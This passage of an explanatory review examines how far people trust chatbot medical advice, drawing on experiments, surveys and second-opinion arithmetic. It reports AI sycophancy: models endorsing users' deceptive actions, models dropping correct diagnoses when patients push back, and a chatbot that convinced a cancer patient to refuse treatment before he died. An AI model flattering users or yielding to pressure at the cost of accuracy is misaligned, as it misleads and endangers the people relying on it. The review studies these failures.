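|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
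| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, but the differences could be due to chance. Only the high-accuracy answers were clearly ahead of the doctors' on trustworthiness and validity. The comparison between the first two rows matters more to someone relying on an answer. Physicians had sorted these answers by quality, and the public's trust in the two groups differed by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

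Doctors who reply on a website are a weak standard of comparison. Some of their replies were clumsy notes with typing errors, and participants found the doctors' replies harder to understand than the AI's, although the two did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. The doctors could not examine anyone, and the participants only imagined being the patient. The study therefore does not show that people would trust a chatbot as much as their own doctor in a consulting room.

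The grading is also a problem, because the physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. An answer could also be put in the low-accuracy group even if three of the four graders chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". Some of the answers that people supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been reasonably good, so the evidence doesn't fully support the study's title.

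Its main result still agrees with the smaller comparison, in which five physicians saw clear differences between models' answers to patients and ten laypeople saw almost none. Language models write in a fluent medical style whether or not the content is right, so the style can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. A reader who trusted every well-written answer would often have been wrong with GPT-3 and would be wrong much less often with the leading models of 2026, but only because the newer models give fewer bad answers.

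### Agreement and flattery

People tend to feel more confident in an idea when someone else shares it, which makes sense if the other person would have objected to a bad idea. Suppose someone's guesses about their health are right half the time, and a chatbot endorses 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance that a guess is right from 50% to 90%. If the chatbot is sycophantic (inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) and endorses 90% of the right guesses but also 70% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance to only 56%.

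In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

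The effect on trust may be weaker for questions of fact, because quarrels seldom have a single right answer and people describing them usually want sympathy. In the British experiment on political knowledge, instructing GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed had no detectable effect on their beliefs afterwards. But the experiment measured beliefs, not trust, and a chatbot that flatters people could still bring them back for more advice even if it doesn't change their minds.

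Flattery can also reduce trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), a study with 224 participants, varied a chatbot's friendliness and whether it adapted its views to the user's. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot was otherwise less friendly. When it was already warm, agreement made it seem less genuine, and people trusted it less. Users can apparently notice sycophancy when it is excessive, but polite agreement in a neutral tone is harder to notice and may therefore inflate trust more.

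Someone who asks "It's just a strain, isn't it?" gives the chatbot a view to agree with. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, matters most when someone wants a second opinion on a diagnosis they already have, because they are asking whether the chatbot agrees.

### People who trust chatbots too little

Plenty of evidence also suggests that people trust advice less when they think it comes from an AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice, labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician using an AI. People who thought an AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. Since only the label differed, the label caused these differences.

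In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Having seen the algorithm make errors may explain part of the difference. The effect of repeated advice from chatbots is a separate question.

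Experts can also be prejudiced against AI. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them less accurate, less complete and weaker than the doctors' answers, while those who didn't know rated the two about equally. The same prejudice may help explain why the dermatology physicians rejected so much correct advice, although some of those rejections may have reflected sensible caution about a tool they had never used.

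Ordinary users are often cautious. People in Yun and Bickmore's small survey were less likely to follow health advice from chatbots than from search engines. Only 18% of Americans who get health information from chatbots call it highly accurate. Experiments with unlabelled text therefore don't show that the public believes whatever a chatbot writes.

Experiments that find too much trust in chatbots mostly measure something different from those that find too little. People who don't know the source judge the text itself, and AI text is clear and well organised, while people who know it came from AI trust it less. Chatbot users always know the source, which lowers their trust in every answer, right or wrong. But length, polish and assured wording still make some answers more persuasive than others, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Someone can therefore be sceptical of chatbots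 in general and, given three answers, still believe the wrong one.

Trusting AI answers less in general also does little to protect people from particular errors. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned about 100 people to be told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted the accurate AI answers less when they were labelled "AI" than when they were labelled "Doctor". The label made no detectable difference to trust in the inaccurate answers, but with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the pattern is real, telling people that an answer came from an AI mainly lowers their trust in good advice.

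## Whether frequent use teaches people when to trust a chatbot

People who use a chatbot often may learn where it fails and rely on it selectively. Or they may get used to trusting it, because most answers, right or wrong, cause no visible trouble. In experiments, people learn how reliable a chatbot is if someone tells them which answers were wrong, but mostly don't learn otherwise. Surveys show that frequent users trust chatbots more, but not that frequent use is the reason.

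### Five conversations with a rigged adviser

Jones and colleagues tested the two predictions in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth, scaled down to the same size, is smoother. Students got only about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

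The adviser was usually a chatbot with secret instructions to argue for a particular answer, even a false one. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so the share who switched shows how much participants relied on it by then. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others never did.

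All 123 students in the first experiment got feedback, and none of the 128 in the second did. In the third, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random. For about half of these students, they also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that named an answer. For the fourth, they recruited 386 American adults online, had some of them play the adviser, and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. The chatbot was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

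The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Right all four times | Right twice | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
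| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, so many students switched because the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question each student had been most confidently right about, so the adviser's answer to it was always wrong. With feedback, 67% of students still followed a chatbot that had been right every time before, and 21% followed one that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, 38% followed the chatbot that had been right every time and 48% followed the one that had been wrong every time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

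The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because those students gave up a correct answer, in which they had been about 95% confident on average, after a chatbot with a good record told them something false. Feedback had taught them how good the chatbot was in general, but not how to recognise when it was wrong. Their choice was still sensible. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so the chatbot's perfect record over four questions was a better guide than their own certainty.

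Even with feedback, people did not fully learn when to trust a chatbot. In the first experiment, 61% of students followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row, though about 40% would have switched answers by chance because they were so unsure. The same students rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. Their trust had fallen further than their reliance, probably because they had no better answer of their own.

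Students without feedback could sometimes tell when the chatbot was wrong. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But at the end they relied on the chatbot just as much as students who had heard only true answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

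Reliance was also high before the chatbot had any record. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. After four correct answers and four rounds of feedback, 90% switched, which was not a statistically significant rise. This comparison understates the growth because more of the early advice was true. Among conversations with equal shares of true and false advice, a perfect record raised switching from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably increases reliance.

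### Human advisers and one-line hints

A human adviser's record had less effect on whether people followed the advice. On the fifth question, 51% of people followed a human with a perfect record and 45% followed one who had been right half the time, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-5, the gap was 35 percentage points. Across all conversations in that experiment, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time.

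The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the subject and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, so this doesn't mean that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The feedback may have confirmed that such an adviser was defending the right answer, but the explanation gave people little reason to trust human advice the next time.

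The one-line hints help to separate the effect of a chatbot's record from that of its persuasiveness, because a hint has no charm and makes no argument. With feedback, students still followed accurate hints more than inaccurate ones (25% against 6%). Conversations were more persuasive overall (42% against 17% for hints), but the effect of a good record was not detectably larger in conversations than with hints. Students may have learned about the chatbot by seeing how often it was right, as they would with a thermometer, rather than by forming a bond with it over five conversations.

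### How far the experiments apply

Real chatbots are seldom wrong five times in a row, and people don't normally instruct them to defend false answers. Participants had all their conversations in one sitting, and these lasted 1.2 minutes on average in the first experiment. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has seen far more than five answers. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, so they had less reason to think hard than someone deciding whether to go to hospital. Everyone who went without feedback was an undergraduate at one American university.

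The design also removed one way people normally judge advisers. If you know a lot about gardening, you can ask a chatbot about roses and see whether it agrees with you. In these experiments, half of the early questions were ones the participant had already answered confidently but wrongly, so participants couldn't judge the chatbot's accuracy by whether it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did learn how good an adviser was without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events, so they could have recognised a bad adviser from an obviously wrong date, such as 1450 for the US constitution. Everyday users may therefore learn more than the students did, at least on subjects they know.

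Frequent use probably won't teach people when to trust a chatbot on subjects they don't know well. The researchers pooled the experiments and estimated how much harder it was for a chatbot to persuade people of a false answer than of a true one. The difference was about 17 percentage points for someone who was 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point for someone who was 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, where they are least able to notice a mistake.

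### Errors that users never notice

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a user notices one wrong answer in five. The user sees two errors and infers that the chatbot is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The error rate that a user sees is the real error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user notices:

visible error rate = 10% × 20% = 2%

More use doesn't correct the user's estimate of the error rate. After 1,000 answers, the user will have noticed about 20 errors, which is still 2%, so the same wrong estimate will be based on ten times as much experience. Frequent users could therefore be more confident than occasional users without being more accurate.

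Experience can also mislead people about which subjects to trust a chatbot on. Suppose a football fan's chatbot gets 5% of answers about football wrong and 20% of answers about medicines wrong. The fan spots every mistake about football but only one in ten about medicines. The chatbot will appear right 95% of the time on football and 98% of the time on medicines, so the fan will trust it more on medicines, where it is wrong four times as often.

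A new model can widen the gap between how good a chatbot looks and how good it is. If an update removes only the two errors that the first user would have noticed, eight answers in 100 are still wrong, but the chatbot now looks perfect to that user. The update justifies only a little more trust.

People also mistakenly reject correct answers. If the same user spots two of the 10 errors and wrongly doubts 10 of the 90 correct answers, they will count 12 errors and estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 88%, very close to the true 90%. A survey asking how often they think the chatbot is right would find them almost perfectly calibrated, even though they would miss eight errors and perhaps reject 10 correct answers.

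The man with the sore calf may have used his chatbot for years to fix spreadsheets and plan meals. He sees an error straight away when a formula doesn't work, and he can taste when a recipe is bad, so his experience is fairly good evidence of how reliable the chatbot is on those subjects, but much weaker evidence of how reliable it is on blood clots.

### Why frequent users might trust chatbots more

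Surveys generally find that people who trust AI more also use it more often. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, found a moderate link after adjustment for age, education and several other differences. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust was about 0.3 standard deviations above average in frequency of use. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) also found a positive link among university students. People who get news from chatbots trust that news far more than others do.

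The two surveys had conflicting results on whether knowledge makes people more sceptical. Chinese respondents who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted it much more, while students who were confident that they understood language models trusted ChatGPT less. In both surveys, people rated their own knowledge, and someone who feels knowledgeable about using AI may have little idea how it produces an answer.

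A more worrying finding is that frequent users are more likely to hold a false belief about vaccines. KFF found that 35% of adults who asked AI about health at least weekly thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never asked AI about health. The gap was larger for social media, where 37% of weekly users thought so, compared with 16% of people who never used it for health. These links remained after KFF adjusted for factors including age, race, education and party.

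KFF reports that using AI for health is linked to belief in myths about measles and mRNA vaccines, but not to belief that Covid-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Fewer than one adult in ten called any given myth definitely true, and people who used AI for health were somewhat more likely than others to give a mixture of uncertain answers.

Such patterns have three possible explanations. One is selection, in which something else leads people both to use chatbots and to hold certain beliefs. Having no trusted doctor or other provider is a strong candidate. Among adults without one, 46% believed or leaned towards believing the claim about Covid-19 deaths, compared with about 24% of those with one. People without a trusted provider also have more reason to ask a chatbot. KFF does not name having a trusted provider among the factors in its adjustment for AI use. Many weekly AI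 users may also get health information from social media.

In reverse causation, the trust or belief comes first and leads to chatbot use. People who already trust chatbots will use them more, and people who doubt vaccines may turn to AI because they don't want to ask a doctor. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who use AI for emotional support, 11 participants described using it more often as they came to trust it. One said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically".

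The remaining explanation is that using chatbots changes people. For vaccine myths, chatbots would have to repeat the myths or otherwise leave users with a false impression. This is possible, but the audit of health answers described earlier singled out nutrition, stem cells and performance supplements as high-risk topics, not vaccines. In the British experiment on political knowledge, people who researched contested topics with a chatbot ended up with more accurate beliefs. Selection and reverse causation therefore seem likelier to explain most of the gap in KFF's poll, though its data can't rule out some harm from chatbot use.

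Trust has not risen consistently as chatbots have spread, which suggests that use does not reliably build trust. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which the share of Americans who had never used AI tools had fallen from 33% to 27%, yet 76% said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. The Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana found that use among Slovenian internet users rose from 51% to 80% in a year, while concern about AI grew. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) classified 197,618 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 and found trust and distrust nearly balanced throughout, with shifts around major model releases.

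Population averages can't answer this question either, because people who start using AI late may be more sceptical than those who started early. People also use tools they don't much trust. Nico Ehrhardt's doctoral research, summarised in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), found that people prefer AI to human experts in some situations even though they often see it as less trustworthy and riskier.

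### What would separate the explanations

Telling these explanations apart requires following the same people over time or, better, deciding at random who uses a chatbot heavily.

| Explanation | What a study following the same people would find | What a trial assigning heavy or light use at random would find |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Heavy users trust more from the start, and changes in use don't lead to changes in trust | No difference in trust between the groups |
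| Reverse causation | Trust rises first and use follows | No difference in trust between the groups |
| A real effect of use | Use rises first and trust follows | The heavy-use group ends up trusting more |

In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) surveyed 387 students of Chinese literature four times in an academic year and compared each student with their own average. Comparing students with each other could mislead, even in a study that follows them over time, because someone who always relies heavily on AI may also always trust it, without either causing the other. When students felt less confident than usual in their creative writing, they tended to rely on AI more than usual at the next survey.

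The study estimated a small effect in the reverse direction, of reliance on confidence, but had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Du and Yu therefore leave open whether reliance also lowers confidence. They studied people's confidence in their own writing, not their trust in AI. But if people with doubts about their health behave the same way, they will turn to chatbots most when they feel least able to judge the answers.

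Even in a perfect trial of heavy and light use, a rise in trust could be either a mistake or a correct response to a good chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to include questions with known answers at the start and end, and measure whether people had become better at following right advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR). Giving feedback to half of each group would show whether experience helps only when people learn about their errors.

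### Month-long trials

No trial has done all of this, but some have assigned people to talk to a chatbot for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging of friendship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

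People's ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness stayed stable over the month, and the friendly versions scored no higher than the cold ones. Yet people who talked to friendly versions reported slightly more reliance, by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information.

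The topic made more difference. People assigned to emotional conversations reported more reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Over the same month, their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness fell relative to the politics group's. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that reliance can grow while people's opinion of the advice gets worse. The finding may not apply to factual questions, since people who talk about their troubles every day may want company more than correct information.

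Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how helpful or likeable people found it. Friendly versions neither improved nor harmed emotional health over the month. People reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the weeks went by, but most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later they were less likely to say goodbye to the chatbot than people who had used it all month. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the difference may not be due to repeated use.

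*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that those who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers also measured trust at the end, so trust could have led to dependence or dependence to trust. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that heavier users showed more dependence, but that the trial had no group who didn't use the chatbot. Without such a group, the trial can't show how much of any change over the four weeks came from using the chatbot.

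### Studies that follow users for longer

*From “usefulness” to “dependence”* (Zhang, 2026) provides the longest record of trust itself, based on surveys of 524 Chinese university students every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. On a seven-point scale, average trust in AI went from 4.38 to 3.96, then 3.92, then 4.49. This dip and recovery fits neither steady growth in trust nor lasting disillusionment. Over the same 18 months, students' concerns about accuracy, misleading information and privacy fell from 6.08 to 4.02.

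Models also improved greatly in that time, so the falling concern may have been justified. If the students' trust was about right in June 2024, nearly the same level in December 2025 could have been too low. Zhang did not test whether students could tell good answers from bad. The sample was also unusual, since four-fifths were women, almost all studied humanities or social sciences, and none of the 524 dropped out in 18 months, which is extremely rare in this kind of research.

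Students who trusted AI more at the start were more likely to intend to keep using it 18 months later. This looks like reverse causation, but Zhang's analysis did not account for students' initial intention to keep using AI. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times and found that trust based on weighing costs and benefits led to trust in AI's competence, which in turn led to emotional trust. They used a standard cross-lagged model, which Du and Yu criticise for confusing lasting differences between people with changes within a person.

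Programming gives users more feedback than most subjects, because faulty code often fails when they run it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students who used an AI assistant, first briefly and then for a longer project. Students were more likely to report rising trust after the brief use and falling trust after the project. We would expect this if people start out too trusting and learn from visible errors, though the project may also have been harder. But among students whose trust had risen at first, 49% reported another rise after the project and 40% reported a fall.

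Knowing about errors doesn't always reduce trust. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI system over time while recognising that it was imperfect. This can be reasonable, because an expert who knows where a tool fails can rely on it more elsewhere, as the optimistic prediction suggests. But logistics experts can judge much of the advice they get, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a swollen leg.

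Studies of long-term users also leave out the people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 no longer used chatbots at all. If the people who quit a chatbot are mostly those who were disappointed with it, average trust among the remaining users will be higher even if nobody's trust has risen. Suppose half of a group rate their trust at three out of seven and the other half at five. If the less trusting half stops using the chatbot, average trust among users rises from four to five.

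*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a small study, did compare users' confidence with their results. It surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the most complex of the mathematical problems, 48% of answers were right, but participants' confidence in their answers was about 35 percentage points higher. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, partly different people each time, and there was no comparison group, so participants may have been overconfident before they started using AI every day.

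## When a chatbot's second opinion adds information

People who can't judge an answer on its own can still compare it with another one. A patient may ask a chatbot whether a doctor's diagnosis sounds right, or take a chatbot's answer to a doctor. The comparison helps only if the doctor and the chatbot make at least some of their mistakes on different cases, and if the patient can do something sensible when their answers differ.

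### How often a second doctor disagrees

Before chatbots, patients who wanted a second opinion usually asked another doctor. According to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a review of published studies, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 13% to 15%.

How often a second opinion differs from the first varies a lot with the illness. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reports that second opinions made a clinically meaningful change to the diagnosis in 13 of 120 cancer cases (11%), including one of 30 colorectal cancers and five of 30 head and neck cancers. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, the second opinion matched the first surgeon's diagnosis in only 53% of 485 patients, but *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites a study with 96% agreement. Doctors often differ more about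 treatment than about diagnosis. Among patients with lung cancer, the second opinion changed the diagnosis in 9% of cases and the treatment advice in 37%.

A different diagnosis does not prove that the first one was wrong, because most of these studies had no independent check on which was right. People who seek second opinions are also unusual. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 15% of 173 patients had a diagnosis when they were referred, so most had no first diagnosis to confirm.

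A second doctor can find new facts as well as reconsider the known ones. Five of the 13 changes in the cancer cases came at least partly from a fresh look at scans from the first hospital. A chatbot given only a patient's summary of what the doctor said has no such material to examine.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs a scan, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both are right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68).

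The doctor and the chatbot may instead tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If the chatbot is wrong in half of the cases where the doctor is wrong, both are wrong in 10% of cases and both are right in 70%. When they agree, the diagnosis is then right 87.5% of the time (0.70/0.80). A chatbot that repeats the doctor's diagnosis always agrees, so the chance that the diagnosis is right stays at the doctor's 80%.

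| Chatbot's errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree | Right overall if a perfect test settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the doctor's | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% | 96% |
| Wrong in half of the doctor's errors | 70% | 10% | 20% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Repeats the doctor | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

When these two advisers disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. A patient who always follows the doctor, always follows the chatbot or tosses a coin will be right 80% of the time overall, the same as with no second opinion. But the patient does learn which cases need more work. A third adviser, also right 80% of the time and independent of the other two, would raise the overall figure to about 90% if the first two were independent of each other and 86% if they shared half of their errors.

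The choice is easier when one adviser is better at that kind of case. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time and the chatbot 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the doctor is right 79% of the time (0.27/0.34), so the patient should still follow the doctor. But the chance that the doctor is wrong has risen from 10% to 21%, which may justify a test that did not seem worthwhile before. If instead the chatbot is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, it is right in 69% of their disagreements.

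Patients seldom know these percentages, but they can often tell which adviser has better information. A doctor who has felt a lump knows something that a typed description leaves out. A chatbot is more likely to add information when the evidence is mostly written down, since leading models outperform physicians on some written cases.

Most diagnostic questions also have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement more convincing. If an adviser who is wrong chooses at random among four wrong diagnoses, two wrong advisers will name the same one only a quarter of the time, and a diagnosis that both advisers agree on will be right 98% of the time. In practice, the same misleading symptom may lead both to the same wrong answer. If they disagree, both may be wrong.

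### How much doctors' and chatbots' mistakes overlap

In the dermatology experiment with the CORA assistant, physicians answered each question before they saw the assistant's answer, so the errors of the two can be compared. From the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, the assistant was wrong in 20% of the decisions where the physician was wrong (44 of 215) and 9% of those where the physician was right (48 of 521). Their errors were correlated, but far from identical. When the physician and the assistant gave the same answer, it was right at least 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the physicians alone and 87.5% for the assistant alone.

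In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset of 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed on an online platform. They asked five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases. When a model missed it, physicians still listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. If physicians' and models' errors were independent, that figure would have been 51%. The models likewise listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that physicians missed, compared with 46% to 66% of all cases.

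Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because some cases are hard for everyone. Even so, combining one physician's list with one model's list gave better results than either alone, and adding a physician helped even when the model was better than the average physician. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models probably miss fewer diagnoses, leaving fewer for a doctor to catch, and the ones they still miss may be harder for doctors too. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary practice.

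Doctors' errors also overlap. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. A chatbot can therefore be as useful as a second human opinion even if its errors aren't fully independent.

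### Telling the chatbot what the doctor said

Suppose the man with the sore calf sees a doctor, who says he has strained a muscle. At home he asks a chatbot, "My doctor says it's a strain. Does that sound right?" The model now generates its second opinion from text that includes the doctor's diagnosis.

Telling a chatbot to form its own view first may not make that view independent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a diagnostic assistant on GPT-4 and told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Some physicians pasted in the case and their own answers together. In the transcripts, the assistant's supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards what the physician had written. The researchers noticed this only after the trial had begun and had not planned to test it, so the evidence is only suggestive. The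 simplest precaution is to leave the physician's diagnosis out of the first message.

In a larger experiment, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond when patients insist on a wrong diagnosis. The models received 1,391 medical cases, rewritten as if patients were describing themselves, and listed five possible diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then argued for one wrong diagnosis in three more messages, without adding any medical facts. On average, the models moved the wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when it was a plausible alternative to the right answer.

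Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which ordinary users could use for free, adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis less often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. But in total, they changed their leading diagnosis to any other diagnosis, right or wrong, in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations. On the exam-style cases, each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had invented. Gemma 3 did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

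When patients expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, the models replaced their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. A neutral question caused far fewer changes in most models. A patient who types "Are you sure? That doesn't seem right" may therefore get a new diagnosis that reflects their doubt rather than their illness.

The conversations were simulated, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates may differ for real users. The simulated patients also had no good reason for their beliefs. A real doctor's diagnosis is evidence, especially if the doctor has examined the patient, and a chatbot that takes it into account may give a more accurate answer. But that answer will be less useful as a check on the doctor, because any agreement partly reflects the doctor's view.

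The arithmetic gives a sense of how much is lost. Take the doctor and chatbot who are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and suppose that the chatbot, once told the doctor's view, gives way in a share *s* of the cases where it would have disagreed:

share of agreements that are right = (0.64 + 0.16*s*) / (0.68 + 0.32*s*)

If the chatbot never gives way, the agreed answer is right 94% of the time. This falls to 89% if it gives way in a quarter of disagreements, and to 86% if it gives way in half. The patient sees more agreement and will probably feel more reassured, although each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

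Leading questions can do the same without mentioning a doctor. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to real health questions that contained false assumptions. When someone asked about a specific disease, such as lymphoma, the models tended to discuss it without first asking about the wider pattern of symptoms. When GPT-5 did correct a false assumption, the correction could be hard to find. In three of ten such answers, it took up no more than 5% of the text.

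### Asking only after bad news

People have more reason to seek a second opinion when they dislike the first, so they check only some of a doctor's mistakes. Suppose a doctor wrongly alarms ten patients and wrongly reassures ten others. If only the alarmed patients consult a chatbot, it can correct at most half of the errors, and the unchecked errors include the missed illnesses.

A patient who wants to avoid treatment is also likely to word the question in a way that favours that answer. The physicians who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* found that models did worse when a patient was anxious or rejected an unwelcome diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, whose chatbot wrongly convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. His son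 consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and they said the chatbot was wrong. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late and died of the cancer.

In the experiment, the most persuasive simulated patients by far were those who said they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them. The models adopted their wrong diagnosis in 43% of conversations. But some people with rare diseases do wait years for a diagnosis, and they may have the most to gain from a second opinion. They would get a more useful one by describing their symptoms and test results first and leaving out their disputes with doctors.

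Repeated asking is also a problem, because someone who keeps asking until they get the answer they want will usually find it, even when every adviser is fairly good. Suppose a doctor is right, and each of five chatbots has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one contradicts the doctor is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

### Asking again, or asking another chatbot

Getting the same answer twice from one chatbot is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 students on a computer science course, who put each of their questions to a model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time for 77% of the results. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, only slightly less than its 52% error rate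 on all the science questions.

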